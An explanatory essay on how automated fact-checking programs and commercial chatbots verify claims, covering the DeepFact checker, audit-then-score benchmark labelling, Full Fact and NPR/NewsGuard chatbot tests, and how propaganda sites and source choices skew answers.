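A fact-checking program usually begins by splitting a text into claims. "Canberra, founded in 1913, is Australia's largest city" contains a true claim and a false one, which need separate verdicts. But a sentence such as "It fell by half the following year" can't be understood without the sentences before it, so a program that extracts it alone may check the wrong claim.

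Next, the program writes search queries and retrieves documents. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) found that most errors arise at this step. In February 2026, researchers asked each of six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news from six regional BBC services. The best chatbot was right 95.6% of the time. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find relevant content, and another 32.7% came from using a different source on the same topic. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Average accuracy was 79.3% for news in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. The researchers attribute the gap to search, because the chatbots often found English pages instead of the Hindi articles.

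The program must also decide which of the retrieved documents to rely on. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the share at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The audit marked this wrong because its answer key came from the BBC article. But the audit doesn't establish which figure is more accurate, and the two sources may have counted different groups.

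Then the program compares the claim with the source. A document can be about the right subject without supporting the claim, as when a claim about patients cites an experiment on mice. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) treats this step as a true-or-false reading test and gives models strategies for taking it. With these strategies, models used over 80% fewer tokens than with unguided reasoning and were about as accurate as methods that need more computation. However, a claim can match its source and still be false if the source is wrong or out of date.

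Finally, the program gives a verdict, which should distinguish evidence against a claim from a failure to find any evidence. A program that treats an unsuccessful search as a refutation will reject true claims. A program may also detect a problem and still give the wrong answer. When the Stanford researchers changed one detail in each question to make its premise false, Gemini 3 Pro identified the false premise 80% of the time but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy fell to 19%.

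### A checker for research reports

AI systems now write long reports that combine many scientific papers, and one sentence may depend on several of them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built a checker for such reports called DeepFact-Eval. It works as follows:

1. Read the whole report to establish what the sentence means.
2. Write several search queries that approach the claim from different directions.
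3. Retrieve documents through Google and summarise them.
4. Ask each document follow-up questions about details that the summary left out.
5. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, search again. Otherwise, give a verdict with reasons.

It judges whole sentences and counts a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is. This avoids errors in splitting sentences into parts, but a sentence with one mistaken detail gets the same label as one that is entirely wrong.

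The researchers tested it on 621 sentences from 15 reports. They counted claims with inconclusive evidence as unsupported, along with those the evidence contradicted.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims that it accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, which uses short search extracts | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| FIRE, which repeats the search until confident | 58.5% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
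| GPT-Researcher, a general research agent | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

The paper's figures imply that about 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have been right that often. SAFE and FIRE did no better. SAFE rejected most of the supported claims, often because its search had failed. GPT-Researcher accepted nearly everything, including many claims whose sources covered the same topic but did not support them.

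Careful checking is expensive. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### Revising the labels when the evidence is better

Huang and colleagues needed reliable labels to test the checker, but found that experts working alone could not provide them. They had PhD-level specialists check reports on questions from their own fields. The claims to check included hidden ones whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers had made most of these by altering a genuine sentence to introduce an error, such as a misattributed source or a reversed cause and effect. The experts were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims.

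This figure mainly shows that experts often miss errors in a long, plausible report. It does not measure their accuracy on ordinary claims, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set contained a planted error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

The researchers' solution, called audit-then-score, allows a checker to challenge the labels:

1. The checker judges every claim in the benchmark.
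2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its verdict and evidence.
3. An auditor, here one of the experts, compares that evidence with the reasons recorded for the current label.
4. If the checker's case is stronger, the auditor changes the label and the reasons.
5. The researchers then score the checker against the revised labels.

The experts first labelled the claims alone, then audited three increasingly capable checkers in turn. The labels' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first audit, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audits together took the rest.

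The results of the first audit suggest that the experts were usually weighing the evidence instead of deferring to the checker. In the table, "right" and "wrong" refer to their verdicts on the 143 hidden claims:

| Before the audit | Claims | Right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, checker right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, checker wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

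The last row shows the method's main weakness. An audit misses shared mistakes, as does rechecking an answer key only where a model disagrees with it. A later checker can reopen the question only if it finds evidence that the others missed.

Audit-then-score can also favour the checkers that take part. Two of the three challengers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so it scored 83.4% on a benchmark that included corrections it had proposed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could adapt a benchmark to a checker's tendencies, and they plan further checks by experts. They also tested DeepFact-Eval on existing datasets and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the labels. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after the review. But reviewing only disagreements can only raise the score, because it also misses cases where the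 checker and the label are both wrong.

### Tests of chatbots that people use

Fact-checkers have also tested commercial chatbots on claims circulating online, and their results seem to conflict. In August 2026, the British charity Full Fact reported that it had found 39 major errors in five months. The same month, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time.

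Just before publishing an article on a claim, Full Fact put a neutrally worded question about it to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini. Many questions were about pictures or videos. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its articles, some models gave corrected answers, often citing those articles, but others did not. Grok withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly wrote that he was not the mayor of New York.

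NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened by correcting the falsehood, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

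NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. For this comparison, an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, although Google's, unlike Bing's, debunked most of the stories.

The two tests measured different things, which explains much of the contrast:

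| | Full Fact, August 2026 | NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Claims that Full Fact was about to debunk, including many images | 15 state-backed stories that NewsGuard had already investigated |
| Access | Through a developer interface | Through the chatbots themselves, with web search |
| Result | A count of errors | A share of answers |

The count of 39 errors can't be converted to an error rate without the number of correct answers. Full Fact's test was also harder because its own article was not yet available for the models to find. Some of the stories in NPR's test had been circulating for months, so there had been more time for corrections to appear online.

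OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact's questions included links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so the model may have made some errors because it couldn't open them. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and found that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's newest generation, made some of the errors too. Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the answers to many of the questions were probably online.

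In October 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported on a different test, in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind the sensitive questions. More often, chatbots gave out-of-date figures or presented rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere. Web search can cause both errors, because it can return a reliable page that answers a slightly different question, such as one about an earlier year or about England alone.

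### Deciding which sources to trust

Looking up evidence gives a model access to facts newer than its training data, which makes the live correction described earlier possible. But a search may find pages that are wrong, so the model needs a way to decide which pages to trust. If it accepts whatever a chosen set of sources supports, those sources determine what it counts as true, as labels do in training, and the model repeats their errors.

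Some sources publish false claims deliberately. Euronews (2025) described a NewsGuard test that used a fabricated report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The report imitated a Romanian news outlet and included an AI-generated copy of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda, a Russian network of false news sites.

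Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, warns that propagandists exploit gaps in online information, where a search finds little apart from their own pages. Research that NPR describes found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's own test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Those sources may have caused the failures, or the failures may have been on subjects with few other sources to cite.

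Counting sources is a poor way to judge a claim. Kohli's formula for effective votes counts 100 sites that all copy one story as a single vote. A program that counts each site separately will treat a coordinated falsehood as well established.

A list of approved publishers is harder to manipulate, but someone has to choose the publishers. NewsGuard's journalists score each site's credibility from 0 to 100. In the study by DeVerna and colleagues, nearly 99% of the sources cited by search-enabled models counted as generally credible on this scale. These sources also leaned to the political left. The researchers could not tell whether this lean came from the models, their search systems or the range of material available online.

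A score for a whole site also cannot show whether an individual claim is true, because good newspapers make mistakes and forgers imitate them. Meta AI told users that a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. The program needed to check whether *Le Point* had published the story, since checking the magazine's reputation would have made the story look more reliable.

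Commercial and legal arrangements also affect which sources a chatbot uses. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages without permission. In the Stanford audit, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. A chatbot may therefore rely on a weaker source because its developer has no right to use a better one, and the user can't easily tell.

But a source can give reasons as well as a label. PolitiFact publishes an analysis with each rating and links to the documents it used. When Wang had a sample of these analyses reviewed, the reviewers usually agreed with the ratings (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A program that reads the analysis can follow the links and may find a mistake in the rating, which a program trained only on the word "false" cannot do. Audit-then-score compares evidence instead of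 counting verdicts for the same reason.

Reading the reasons helps only if the evidence needed to correct an error already exists. Huang and colleagues note that their checker cannot run experiments, so it can judge a claim only against the existing literature. In the 1970s, such a checker would probably have found little support for the bacterial explanation of stomach ulcers, and many respected sources against it.
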